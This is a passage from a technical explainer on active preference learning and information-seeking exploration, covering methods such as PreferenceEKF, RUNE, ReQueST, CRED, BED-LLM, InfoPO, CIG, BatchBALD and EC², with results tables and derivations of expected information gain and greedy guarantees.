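| Dropout | One network with randomly switched-off units | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | A Gaussian around the trained weights | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
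| Last-layer sampling | Samples of the final layer's weights only | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

Last-layer sampling was about as accurate, but a run took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF and 355 for Laplace. The ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. The other methods are slower partly because they retrain on every earlier reply. When the researchers cut that training to match PreferenceEKF's, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences. PreferenceEKF's advantage over asking random questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

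The ensemble's deficit was smaller with more models. In a separate test with three seeds, PreferenceEKF typically gave an unseen reply a probability of about 80% with five sampled models, while an ensemble of five networks gave it about 60%. With 100 models each, the figures were 77% and 73%. A large ensemble can therefore come close, but it requires training all 100 networks. In a calibration test on one task, PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies most closely, while the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score, the mean squared error of those probabilities.

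Zhou and Biyik also tested image inputs, using three tasks from V-D4RL, a version of the collection with camera views. They took a network already trained to recognise images, fine-tuned it on 150 labelled comparisons, and ran the filter only on the layers that turn its output into a reward. PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble, and dropout did worse. This starting set was much larger than the eight comparisons used before, so these results are weaker evidence about learning from very few replies.

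Better reward models did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards for the 12 D4RL tasks were similar across all five methods, and equal to or slightly worse than those trained on the true reward. With real replies from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a single Gaussian belief about one person's reward cannot represent. They also leave open whether the method would work for reward models the size of today's large language models.

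## What differs between acting for information and asking for it, and can the two be combined?

Zhou and Biyik's program could ask about any of 150,000 recorded pairs of trajectories, in any order. A robot in a maze has no such freedom, because it can observe the far end only by going there. The two families use the same formula for expected information gain, but they apply it under very different conditions:

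| | Acting for information | Asking for information |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | How the environment responds to actions | How much a person values each behaviour |
| Observation | The next state, often many numbers at once | A choice, worth at most one bit between two options |
| Access | The agent has to travel to an informative state | The system picks a query from a pool or constructs one |
| Optimiser | Policy training on a reward that changes as the agent learns | A ranking of candidate queries |
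| Main cost | Time, damage and steps that the agent cannot undo | A person's attention |
| Assumed noise | Randomness in the environment | Inconsistent choices, most often between options of similar value |

### Bits, costs and noise

Observing the next state can provide far more information than observing a person's choice. Suppose 20 independent quantities each have a prior variance of 1, and a robot's sensors measure all of them in one step with a noise variance of 0.01. Each measurement provides ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or 3.3 bits, so the step provides about 67 bits. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so a person would have to answer at least 67 such questions to provide as much. Adding options raises this limit slowly, since a choice among K options provides at most log₂ K bits, or 3 bits for eight options. However, all 67 of the robot's bits could be about how its joints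 move, without indicating whether the person wants it to hurry.

Picking a question from a pool is also computationally simpler, because the previous question doesn't restrict the next one. An exploring agent has to learn a whole sequence of actions that leads to the informative state, and the reward it learns from shrinks as it learns.

The damage an agent may do by acting and the time a person spends answering its questions are harder to measure on one scale. Expected information gain doesn't account for damage, so an agent that seeks only information has no reason to avoid falling down a staircase, and its first fall may be very informative. An irreversible action also limits what the agent can learn, because it can no longer observe whatever it left behind. Asking about a dangerous manoeuvre takes no more of a person's time than asking about a safe one, provided that the system can show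 the manoeuvre without performing it.

A learner that asks questions has more control over noise than one that acts. If a patch of ice makes a robot's wheels slip at random, the robot can only go elsewhere or try again. A system that asks questions can make the replies more reliable by choosing options that are further apart in value. However, repeating an action works better than repeating a question, because each slip may be independent of the last, while someone who misunderstood a pair of clips will probably misunderstand it again. The Bradley-Terry model still treats the two replies as independent evidence.

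### Why poor exploration limits the questions

A person can compare only behaviour that someone has generated, so the questions a system can ask depend on how well it, or whoever collected its data, has explored. Suppose a delivery robot needs to learn how much its owner minds it crossing grass, but none of its recorded routes touches grass. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the grass feature is zero for both routes in every pair, so the weight on grass does not affect the probabilities of the owner's replies. Unless the prior links that weight to another, no query in the pool can provide information about it, whichever acquisition function is used.

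Ordinary training can keep such a gap open indefinitely. It steers the policy towards behaviour that the current reward model scores highly, so new clips tend to resemble those that people have already judged. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example, in which a simulated agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap in the upper right. The agent starts at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test. One baseline followed the current reward model during training and another moved at random. Both rarely went near the trap, so there was almost no chance to ask people about it. The resulting reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and the agents trained on them failed in 75% of test runs.

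### RUNE: visiting what the reward models disagree about

One remedy is to send the agent to places where a question would be useful. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same comparisons and give the agent the reward

r = mean of the three predictions + β_t × their standard deviation

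β_t = β₀ (1 − ρ)^t

where β₀ is 0.05 and ρ sets how fast the bonus fades over t training steps. The method, RUNE, resembles SOMBRL's bonus for uncertain dynamics, but here the uncertainty is about what a person wants.

When an agent with a dynamics ensemble takes an uncertain action, the next state immediately shows which networks predicted badly. Under RUNE, exploring only adds a clip to the agent's records, and the reward models learn nothing from that clip until someone compares it with another. After the last question, the reward models get no new data, so only the decay of β_t ends the exploration.

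The standard deviation can also be high where no comparison would help. If three networks are identical except that one predicts a reward 0.2 higher for every state, the standard deviation is above zero everywhere, but all three predict the same answer to every comparison of equal-length clips. Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping all predicted rewards between −1 and 1.

RUNE was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with a program answering the preference questions by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. Most tests added RUNE to PEBBLE, an existing algorithm that explores widely before it asks its first question. Bonuses for dynamics disagreement, prediction error and novel states all helped PEBBLE learn from less experience, and RUNE helped more. RUNE also needs less computation than dynamics disagreement, because PEBBLE already trains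 the reward models that RUNE uses.

When Liang and colleagues halved the number of comparisons, RUNE raised the final success rate on all seven tasks. It rose from 0.94 to 0.99 on opening a drawer with 5,000 comparisons, from 0.64 to 0.80 on unlocking a door with 2,500, and from 0.35 to 0.51 on pressing a button with 10,000 and PrefPPO as the underlying algorithm. The learned rewards also came closer to the true reward on one task.

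Each of these averages comes from five runs, so a single run may account for some of the differences. On closing a door with 500 comparisons, RUNE scored 1 and PEBBLE scored 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The number of comparisons is also large for a real person. At ten seconds each, 10,000 would take about 28 hours.

### ReQueST: asking about imagined behaviour

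Reddy and colleagues remove the need to travel. Their method, ReQueST, first collects data with random actions and trains a generative model on it, which can then produce trajectories that never took place. To construct a query, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is an acquisition function, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe rather than comparing trajectories, so each label gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

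ReQueST constructs queries with four acquisition functions. One favours trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and another favours trajectories unlike those already labelled. A third favours the highest predicted reward, which gives the user a chance to catch reward hacking, where bad behaviour gets a high score. The fourth favours the lowest predicted reward, to collect enough examples of unsafe states.

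The disagreement score is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's mean prediction p̄ to each network's prediction p_i. Reddy and colleagues remark that they did not compare it with the mutual information that Houlsby and colleagues used. But expanding the logarithm gives, for m networks,

(1/m) Σ KL( p_i ‖ p̄ ) = H( p̄ ) − (1/m) Σ H( p_i )

and the right side is that mutual information, estimated with the ensemble. So ReQueST's disagreement score is expected information gain under another name, averaged over the steps of a trajectory.

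In the square with the trap, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting the trap during reward learning, and the agent never entered an unsafe state in the test. ReQueST also beat the same two kinds of baseline at a car-racing game with image inputs, where the baselines' questions were less varied and rarely concerned unsafe states. All the users were simulated, and each result averages three random seeds.

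The comparison in the square mostly measures the benefit of access to more states, because the baselines could ask only about states they had reached. Reddy and colleagues tested the acquisition functions more fairly against a baseline that drew random trajectories from the same generative model. ReQueST learned faster in the square and on a digit-recognition task, and did significantly better at car racing. The acquisition functions therefore helped beyond the benefit of being able to ask about imagined behaviour.

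How realistic the queries should be depends on the task. The researchers designed the square task to need a low λ, meaning a weak penalty on unrealistic queries, and it did. In car racing, ReQueST did best when it used only trajectories possible under its dynamics model. Users may also be unable to understand unrealistic queries.

ReQueST still depends on exploration, but it happens earlier, when the generative model is trained. In the digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the generative model was trained on all ten. A model trained without any 3s would have had trouble generating one for a query. The random actions used to collect the generative model's training data can also lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues respond that one generative model can serve many later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated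 for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random actions.

### CRED: changing the environment

Even a good set of routes may reveal little if the map is unsuitable. If every path across grass is also longer than the paved one, an owner who hates grass and an owner who doesn't mind it would both choose the pavement. To tell them apart, the system needs a map on which crossing the grass saves time.

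Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, construct such maps. Their method, CRED, assumes a weighted sum of known features and chooses each question with two nested searches:

1. The outer search proposes an environment, for example by changing the terrain on a map.
2. The program samples reward weights from the posterior and keeps a set that point in very different directions.
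3. For each set of weights, it trains a policy as if those weights were the true ones, and records the route that the policy takes.
4. It computes the expected information gain for every pair of routes and keeps the best pair.
5. The outer search uses that score to propose a better environment, and the program finally asks about the best pair it has found.

The researchers call steps 2 to 4 counterfactual reasoning. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and tries environments that look promising or whose scores are uncertain. Each grid map has 225 cells, too many to search directly, so a neural network first compresses the map into a few numbers.

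Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users, first on grids of brick, gravel, sand and grass, and then on street maps where routes differ in distance, travel time and slope. The system learned on one grid, or on a small artificial street network, and the test was on maps it had not used for learning. These are the mean results at the end of training:

| Method | Reward lost, grids | Actions matching the best policy, grids | Reward lost, streets |
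|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from random routes | 4.43% | 92% | 0.33% |
| Routes from the average belief, with some random actions | 6.32% | 93% | 0.62% |
| The same, with environment design | 4.77% | 92% | 3.49% |
| Counterfactual reasoning alone | 4.54% | 92% | 1.72% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 98% | 0.01% |

Compared with the best baseline, CRED cut the loss by 84% on the grids and 97% on the streets. It converged within 15 questions, while random routes took about 25 when they converged at all. The 97% reduction is small in absolute terms, from a third of a percent to almost zero, and Tung and colleagues report statistical significance only for the grids. CRED's loss on the grids also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.58 percentage points.

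Neither half of CRED, counterfactual reasoning or environment design, was much use alone. Counterfactual reasoning did no better than random routes on the grids and clearly worse on the streets. Adding environment design to the average-belief method also made that method worse on the streets. This is probably because different weights often lead to the same route on a fixed map, while a new map helps little if both routes come from the same policy. Random routes did well partly because they did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features and could make useful questions even when they were poor routes for a robot to take.

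CRED's main practical drawback is that it has to train many policies. If the outer search tried ten maps with five sets of weights each, the program would train 50 policies before asking one question. CRED also assumes that a person's preferences on an imaginary map carry over to real ones.

### Questions as actions in a conversation

In a conversation, asking a question is also an action. It uses up a turn, may annoy the user, and draws a reply that becomes part of the history the assistant uses to choose what to say next. The assistant can make that choice by ranking candidates at each turn, as a robot with a pool of queries does, or by training a policy, as an exploring agent does.

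Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, take the first approach and leave the language model itself unchanged. In a game of 20 Questions, their program repeats these steps:

1. The model lists about 15 things the answer could be. The program removes any that conflict with an earlier reply, meaning that the model gives that reply a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely.
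2. The model proposes 15 questions.
3. For each question, the program reads the probability of each reply under each possible answer, and computes the expected information gain from these probabilities.
4. It asks the question with the highest score.

In an example about identifying a mystery celebrity, asking whether the person is European provides 0.80 bits of information. Asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal provides only 0.01 bits, although the answer is nearly as unpredictable, because knowing who someone is seldom tells you which they prefer.

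These are the success rates for GPT-4o after 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category:

| How the program picks a question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasons first, then writes one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picks from BED-LLM's candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most even split of the possible answers | 83% | 63% | 40% |
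| Highest entropy of the reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Expected information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| The same, without removing conflicting answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across six models, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct questions. Without the filter (last row), however, computing expected information gain gave worse results than not computing it on two of the three categories. Expected information gain is of little use when it is computed from wrong beliefs, and language models often produce candidates that contradict earlier answers. For example, after being told that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

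The models in these tests date from 2024, so current ones may gain less. BED-LLM also takes more computation. With one 72-billion-parameter model, it took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for direct questions.

Choudhury and colleagues also had the program learn people's taste in films, which is closer to preference learning. A language model played 200 users, with profiles based on real film ratings. As each user, it answered five multiple-choice questions and then rated the films the program recommended. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those based on direct questions, but the advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions. Choosing questions by the entropy of the reply was no better than asking directly.

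Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead train the assistant. A separate user model estimates what kind of person the user is, and the assistant receives an intrinsic reward on each turn for improving that estimate. In their example, a tutor starts with even odds that a student prefers hands-on activities or stories. It asks how the student likes to learn, and the reply raises the probability of stories to 90%. Conventional training would reward the assistant only at the end of the conversation, which makes it hard to tell that this question was the useful step.

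Whether the tutor is rewarded for confusion depends on how improvement is defined. Under VIME's reward, the tutor would earn 0.53 bits for this reply and another 0.74 if a confusing second reply returned the belief to even odds. If the reward were instead the rise in the probability of the student's true type, the tutor would gain 0.4 for the first reply and lose 0.4 for the second, for a total of zero. This version requires knowing the true type during training, which is easy with simulated users and difficult with real ones.

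A reward based on beliefs also does not specify what form a good question should take. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) describes a film recommender whose reward is the reduction in entropy on each turn. Two responses to a request for a comedy had similar interactivity scores, 0.9 and 0.8, but reduced entropy by 1.728 and 0.733 respectively. Asking about kinds of comedy can be a good way to learn someone's taste, but so can suggesting a few films and asking for an opinion, which also helps the user in the same turn.

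*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no model of the user. After a reply arrives, it compares the probability of the assistant's actual next action with the probability the same action would have had if the reply had read "No information found." The increase in log-probability, averaged over the words or word fragments of the action, is the reward for the question that produced the reply. This reward has the most influence when a group of attempts at the same task all end with similar scores, because the scores then give the assistant little to learn from. On tasks such as travel planning and collaborative coding, InfoPO did 14% to 16% better than methods based on GRPO, a standard algorithm that learns by comparing such attempts.

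This reward measures how much a reply influences the assistant, which can differ from how much the assistant needs the reply. Kong and colleagues state that an assistant must collect a minimum total reward to succeed reliably, and that this minimum is log M if it always identifies which of M equally likely goals the user has. A simple case seems to contradict this. Suppose a travel assistant needs to know which of two airports and which of two dates the user wants, and always asks about the airport first. The theorem's version of the reward averages over possible replies instead of using a placeholder. Under that version, the reply about the airport earns no reward because the assistant asks about the date next either way. The reply about the date earns one bit because it determines the booking. The assistant always succeeds with a total of one bit, but the theorem requires two. Using the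 placeholder probably reduces the problem in practice, because an assistant given no information would likely ask about the airport again, so the real reply would change its next action.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) avoids this dependence on the next action. Its immediate reward grows with the number of useful pieces of information a reply provides, up to a cap, and a second term estimates how well the conversation can go from there. The score for a whole conversation also includes a fixed penalty for every turn. A question that produces nothing new gets the average estimate for the questions available at that point, minus the penalty for one turn.

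## How should several observations be valued together?

A question that is informative on its own may add nothing if an earlier question has already provided the same information. Similarly, a robot whose planned route passes the same unfamiliar object twice may learn nothing new the second time. BALD and ensemble disagreement score each observation as if it were the next one to arrive, so adding up these scores over a batch of questions or a planned route can count the same information several times.

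Suppose a person either likes or dislikes speed, with equal probability, and answers any question about speed in line with that preference 90% of the time. Two such questions, scored separately, are worth 0.53 bits each, or 1.06 bits in total. But the preference is a single yes-or-no fact, so there is only one bit to learn.

### The chain rule

Let I(θ; y) stand for the expected information gain about θ from observing y. The chain rule gives the value of a whole sequence:

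I(θ; y₁, …, y_T) = I(θ; y₁) + I(θ; y₂ | y₁) + … + I(θ; y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each term is the gain the learner expects from one observation given the earlier ones, averaged over their possible values. The rule follows from the first form of expected information gain, which makes each term the expected entropy of θ before an observation minus the expected entropy after it. The intermediate entropies cancel in the sum, leaving the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end.

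For the two questions about speed, the pair of replies has 1.68 bits of entropy, of which 0.94 would remain if the learner knew the preference. The pair therefore gives 0.74 bits of information about the preference, of which the second reply contributes only 0.21.

Observations can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose the person answers without error, except for a 50% chance that they have the two answer buttons mixed up. A reply about speed alone then provides no information about the preference. A control question with an obvious answer doesn't either, because it shows only whether the buttons are mixed up. Together, the two replies reveal the preference and are worth a full bit, although their separate scores add up to zero.

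This cannot happen if the observations are independent once θ is known. In that case y₁ has no effect on how unpredictable y₂ is given θ, so

I(θ; y₂ | y₁) = H(y₂ | y₁) − H(y₂ | θ) ≤ H(y₂) − H(y₂ | θ) = I(θ; y₂)

The inequality holds because knowing y₁ cannot raise the average entropy of y₂. The Bradley-Terry model is usually applied with this independence assumed. The assumption fails if someone mixes up the buttons, because that one mistake affects both replies.

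### Conditional Information Gain

MAX, the planning agent that sometimes went back and forth between two uncertain states, scored each imagined step separately and added up the scores. Joseph and colleagues derive a reward, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), that instead estimates the terms of the chain rule. An older method computed these terms with Gaussian process models of the dynamics, which limited it to problems with few state variables.

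CIG uses the same kind of agent as Plan2Explore, with a world model that imagines 15 steps at a time and five small networks that predict each next internal state. Let δ_k(t) be the difference between network k's prediction at step t and the average prediction. The disagreement kernel compares every pair of steps j and t:

K_jt = (1/M) Σ_k δ_k(j) · δ_k(t)

Here M is the number of networks. The entry K_tt is the ordinary disagreement at step t, which Plan2Explore uses as its reward. The entry for two different steps is large when the same networks deviate from the average in the same direction at both. Seeing the outcome of one step would then probably also remove much of the disagreement at the other.

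The value of the whole imagined sequence is

J = log det( K + σ²d · I )

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of variables in the internal state, and σ² is the variance of the noise in each. The term σ²d, called the ridge, keeps the logarithm finite and makes disagreements smaller than the noise count for little. A standard matrix factorisation splits J exactly into one reward per step:

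r_t = log( K_tt + σ²d − kᵀ (K_past + σ²d · I)⁻¹ k )

K_past is the kernel for the earlier steps, and k is the list of entries that link step t to them. The subtracted term is the disagreement that the earlier steps already explain.

With two steps, the second reward simplifies to

r₂ = log( K₂₂ + σ²d − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + σ²d) )

Suppose both steps have a disagreement of 1 and the ridge is 0.1. The first reward is ln 1.1, or about 0.10, and the second would be the same if the steps were unrelated. If the entry linking them is 0.9, the second reward falls to ln(1.1 − 0.81/1.1), or about −1.01. Some other cases put this number in context:

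| Second step | Disagreement K₂₂ | Link K₁₂ | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mostly a repeat | 1 | 0.9 | −1.01 |
| An exact repeat | 1 | 1 | −1.66 |
| Already familiar | 0 | 0 | −2.30 |

An exact repeat still receives a higher reward than a familiar step, which is correct because a second noisy observation of something uncertain provides a little information. The negative signs don't matter because the program standardises the rewards before training the policy. Adding up the disagreements would give the mostly repeated step full credit.

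The kernel also has to compensate for the small size of the ensemble. If the five networks are treated as the only possible models, exploration can only reveal which of the five is right. That is at most 2.3 bits of information, and when the internal state has hundreds of variables, one observation usually provides all of it. All later steps would then appear worthless. Joseph and colleagues show that a full covariance matrix of the predictions has this problem because its rank (the number of independent directions it can represent) is at most four. Their kernel sums over the variables, which raises the limit on the rank to at least 800, far more than the 15 steps require.

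However, J no longer bounds the true information gain, and the kernel can miss some overlaps between observations. If two networks disagree about a robot's position at one step and its speed at the next, the kernel entry linking the steps is zero, even though observing the position would show which network to trust about the speed. Treating the two disagreements as unrelated may still be better for real exploration, since a network that is right about position can easily be wrong about speed.

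### Twelve tests of the conditional reward

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards on twelve tasks, with five seeds each. All the agents used the same world model and received no reward from the task. In the grid worlds, the score was how often an agent happened to solve the task. In the robot tasks, the score was the share of possible places, configurations or subtasks the agent had reached. Five of the twelve tasks were copies of others with a distractor added, such as floor or wall colours that changed at random whenever the agent took a certain action.

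Among the alternatives, APT rewards internal states that are far from others in the same batch, and E3B rewards novelty within the current run. The researchers also tried multiplying E3B's reward by disagreement.

| Task | Without a distractor | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | CIG had about ten times the successes of disagreement | CIG first, disagreement second, the rest near zero |
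| Fetching a key from a side room | CIG and APT about level | CIG first, disagreement second, the rest near zero |
| Locked and blocked doors | APT had about twice CIG's successes | CIG first, disagreement second, the rest near zero |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | CIG covered the maze soonest | CIG kept nearly all its coverage, the others less |
| Puzzle with nine linked buttons | CIG, APT and prediction error about level | E3B times disagreement first |
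| Robot arm with three cubes | CIG first, by its widest margin among the robot tasks | Not tested |
| Robot arm with buttons, a drawer and a window | Disagreement and random network distillation finished before CIG | Not tested |

CIG had the best average and a greater than 79% chance of beating any given alternative on a randomly chosen task. APT won with the locked doors, but only when there was no distractor. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for CIG's loss on the button puzzle with a distractor. Without the distractor, APT reached about the same coverage as CIG on that puzzle, with roughly ten times as many button presses.

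CIG and the disagreement agent used identical ensembles, so the gap between them comes from the reward. In a further maze experiment, agents without the correction for earlier steps learned more slowly, agents that used the full covariance matrix soon stopped making progress, and removing the ridge made no clear difference. The correction matters most where nearby steps have much in common, as when a robot is still learning to walk. Late in training, it removed 10% to 25% of the disagreement at the most uncertain steps and almost none elsewhere.

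Keller and colleagues found the opposite, with plain disagreement performing much better than CIG. They measured how useful the finished world models were, on tasks without deliberate distractors, while Joseph and colleagues measured where the agents went. Both results could be correct, but they don't settle whether avoiding overlap produces better models. CIG took only about 10% more time than Plan2Explore's reward, though the time needed for the factorisation grows with the cube of the number of steps and could become prohibitive over hundreds of them.

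### BatchBALD and duplicated questions

Overcounting had already caused trouble for programs that ask people for labels. BALD assumes that the learner updates after every answer, but retraining a large network each time takes too long, and an expert may not want to wait between questions. Programs therefore commonly asked about the ten or so highest-scoring items at once, which amounts to valuing the batch by the sum of its separate scores.

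Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole:

I(θ; y₁, …, y_b) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ E[ H(y_i | θ) ]

The second term is a simple sum because the model treats the labels as independent given θ. The first term is harder to compute, since ten images of digits have 10¹⁰ possible combinations of labels. The program builds the batch one image at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint score most. It goes through every combination of labels for about the first four images, then switches to 10,000 random samples.

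Suppose we can ask two of three questions, the two about speed and a third, worth 0.40 bits, about an unrelated preference. Adding BALD's separate scores gives 1.06 bits for the two speed questions and 0.93 for one question of each kind, so we would ask the two speed questions. The joint score is 0.74 bits for the two speed questions and 0.93 for one of each kind, so we would ask one of each.

Kirsch and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version they added two copies of every training image, each with slight random noise. When they chose ten images at a time, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still did well.

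BALD also did much worse as batches grew on the original images, without the duplicates added to expose the problem. With batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels over six runs to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, compared with 120 and 250 for BALD. BatchBALD's results were close to those of BALD when it chose one image at a time.

### The guarantee for greedy choice

BatchBALD is greedy, meaning that it adds the best next item without checking whether a different combination would be better. Searching every combination is impossible for large pools, but greedy choice has a guarantee when the score is submodular. Golovin and Krause (2010) describe submodularity as diminishing returns, where an item helps a small set more than it helps a larger set containing it. For a score f, any sets A ⊆ B, and any item x outside B,

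f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B)

The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive for a score that starts at zero and never falls when the set grows. Let OPT be the score of the best set of b items. Adding that whole set to the current one would close the gap to OPT, and by diminishing returns its items would contribute at least as much if each were added alone. At least one of them must therefore close 1/b of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After b choices, the remaining gap is at most

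(1 − 1/b)^b × OPT < OPT / e

so the greedy set scores at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the maximum.

Bıyık and colleagues use a version of this result for preference queries in which the greedy learner can ask more questions than the best sequence contains. To reach a fraction 1 − ε of that sequence's information, the learner needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions, or about 2.3 times as many for 90%. They assume a finite pool of queries and no sampling error.

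Their proof also relies on mutual information being submodular. This is guaranteed if the replies are independent given the person's reward weights, an assumption missing from the proof. The assumption holds in their model of how people choose, but it would fail for the person with the mixed-up buttons. In that case, both useful questions score zero, so a greedy learner has no reason to ask either.

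### When the next question depends on the last reply

The guarantee compares greedy choice with the best list of questions fixed in advance. A learner that receives each reply before choosing its next question needs a stronger property, which Golovin and Krause call adaptive submodularity. It means that no sequence of replies can increase the value of a remaining question.

Expected information gain lacks this property even when the replies are independent. In the earlier example of a person who cares about either how a robot drives or how it cooks, asking for a favourite among the four driving styles is worth one bit at first. If the person first says they care about driving, the question is worth two bits, and if they say cooking, it is worth nothing. The average is still one bit, which satisfies ordinary submodularity, but the reply "driving" has doubled the question's value.

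Greedy questioning nevertheless works well when answers are free of error. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, describe generalised binary search, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability. For yes-or-no questions of equal cost, this is the same as picking the largest information gain. Its average number of questions is at most

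ln(1 / p_min) + 1

times the lowest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 7.9. Guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than log n for n hypotheses is computationally intractable.

Noise changes this. Golovin and colleagues handle it by splitting each hypothesis into several versions, one for every pattern of errors that could occur. The learner then has to find the right group of versions, but not the true version within it. If it scores questions by how much they reveal about all the versions, it can waste questions on differences within a group. In their simplest example, each of n equally likely possibilities has its own yes-or-no test, and the learner only needs to know whether the last possibility is true. One test would be enough, but binary search rates all the tests equally, so it may try them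 in order and use about n/2.

Counting only information about the group fixes this example, but it can work poorly when tests are valuable only in combination. Golovin and colleagues prove that a greedy learner using this score can then need on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best policy.

For example, suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is in one of 100 sealed envelopes and the other 99 are blank. The learner can also read a list that shows which envelope has the answer. The list provides no information about the answer itself, so it scores zero, while each envelope scores 0.01 bits. The greedy learner therefore opens envelopes one after another, 50.5 on average, although reading the list first would get the answer in two steps.

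Golovin and colleagues propose a remedy called EC², for equivalence class edge cutting. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses that belong to different groups, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An observation cuts an edge when it rules out at least one of its two hypotheses, and the learner picks the test expected to cut the most weight. In the envelope example, the edges have a total weight of 0.25. Opening an envelope cuts 0.007 on average, and reading the list cuts almost all of it, so EC² reads the list first. This score is adaptive submodular, and the researchers prove that the average cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible.

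These failures are worst cases and may be rare in practice. Golovin and colleagues tested a fast approximation of EC² by using it to choose lotteries that would help identify which economic theory best describes people's decisions. It usually did better than information gain in simulations, but information gain did marginally better when they allowed the theories' parameters a wider range.

Later work identifies when greedily maximizing information gain works well. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that the greedy approach gains close to the maximum information even under persistent noise, as long as different outcomes remain sufficiently distinguishable. Otherwise, the greedy learner can fail to pick informative tests. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives conditions under which greedy choice is exactly optimal for a series of noisy measurements,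 and examples where it is not. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that a greedy rule can perform arbitrarily badly when tests complement one another. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) draws on EC² to select batches for neural networks.

### The alarm environment

An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to be greedy, because its policy maximises the total reward over many steps. But the wrong experience can still give a higher total. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study this by assuming that the agent finds the best policy for its reward and asking what the agent learns by following it.

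In the main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. Play does not reveal this, but the display stays on and shows digits and colours generated by a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

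Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record from one could be used to produce a convincing record of the other. An agent that inspected can produce a convincing record of play by copying down when the alarm rang and generating the display's output from the known rule. An agent that played cannot produce a convincing record of inspection, because however long it has heard nothing, the alarm may be about to ring or may never ring. Any rule for filling in the missing answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases. Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration.

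Several intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play, including one based on counts and one based on how surprising each observation is. Expected information gain favours inspection if the agent discounts later rewards or stops after a fixed number of steps.

### When the path outweighs the evidence

Rewarding changes in belief is not enough to guarantee good exploration, because the total can depend on how the changes are spread out. Viteri and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the unknown is a string of four random bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. The alternative reveals three of them, one at a time, and the fourth never. These are the total rewards without discounting:

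| Reward for each update | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger: squared changes in the square roots of probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute: sizes of the changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards favour the action that reveals less. The absolute reward for a single update can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns. But the agent earns 1 each time it rules out half of the remaining strings, so three such steps earn 3, which is more than any single update can earn.

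Information gain avoids this because of the chain rule. Each step's expected gain is the expected drop in entropy, so the intermediate entropies cancel when the gains are added, however the learning is divided into steps. The total is four bits if no uncertainty remains and three if one bit remains. The Brier reward works the same way with a different measure of uncertainty. The cancellation holds only in expectation under the agent's own beliefs. In a single run, an agent can still collect extra reward when its beliefs change and then change back, as with VIME.

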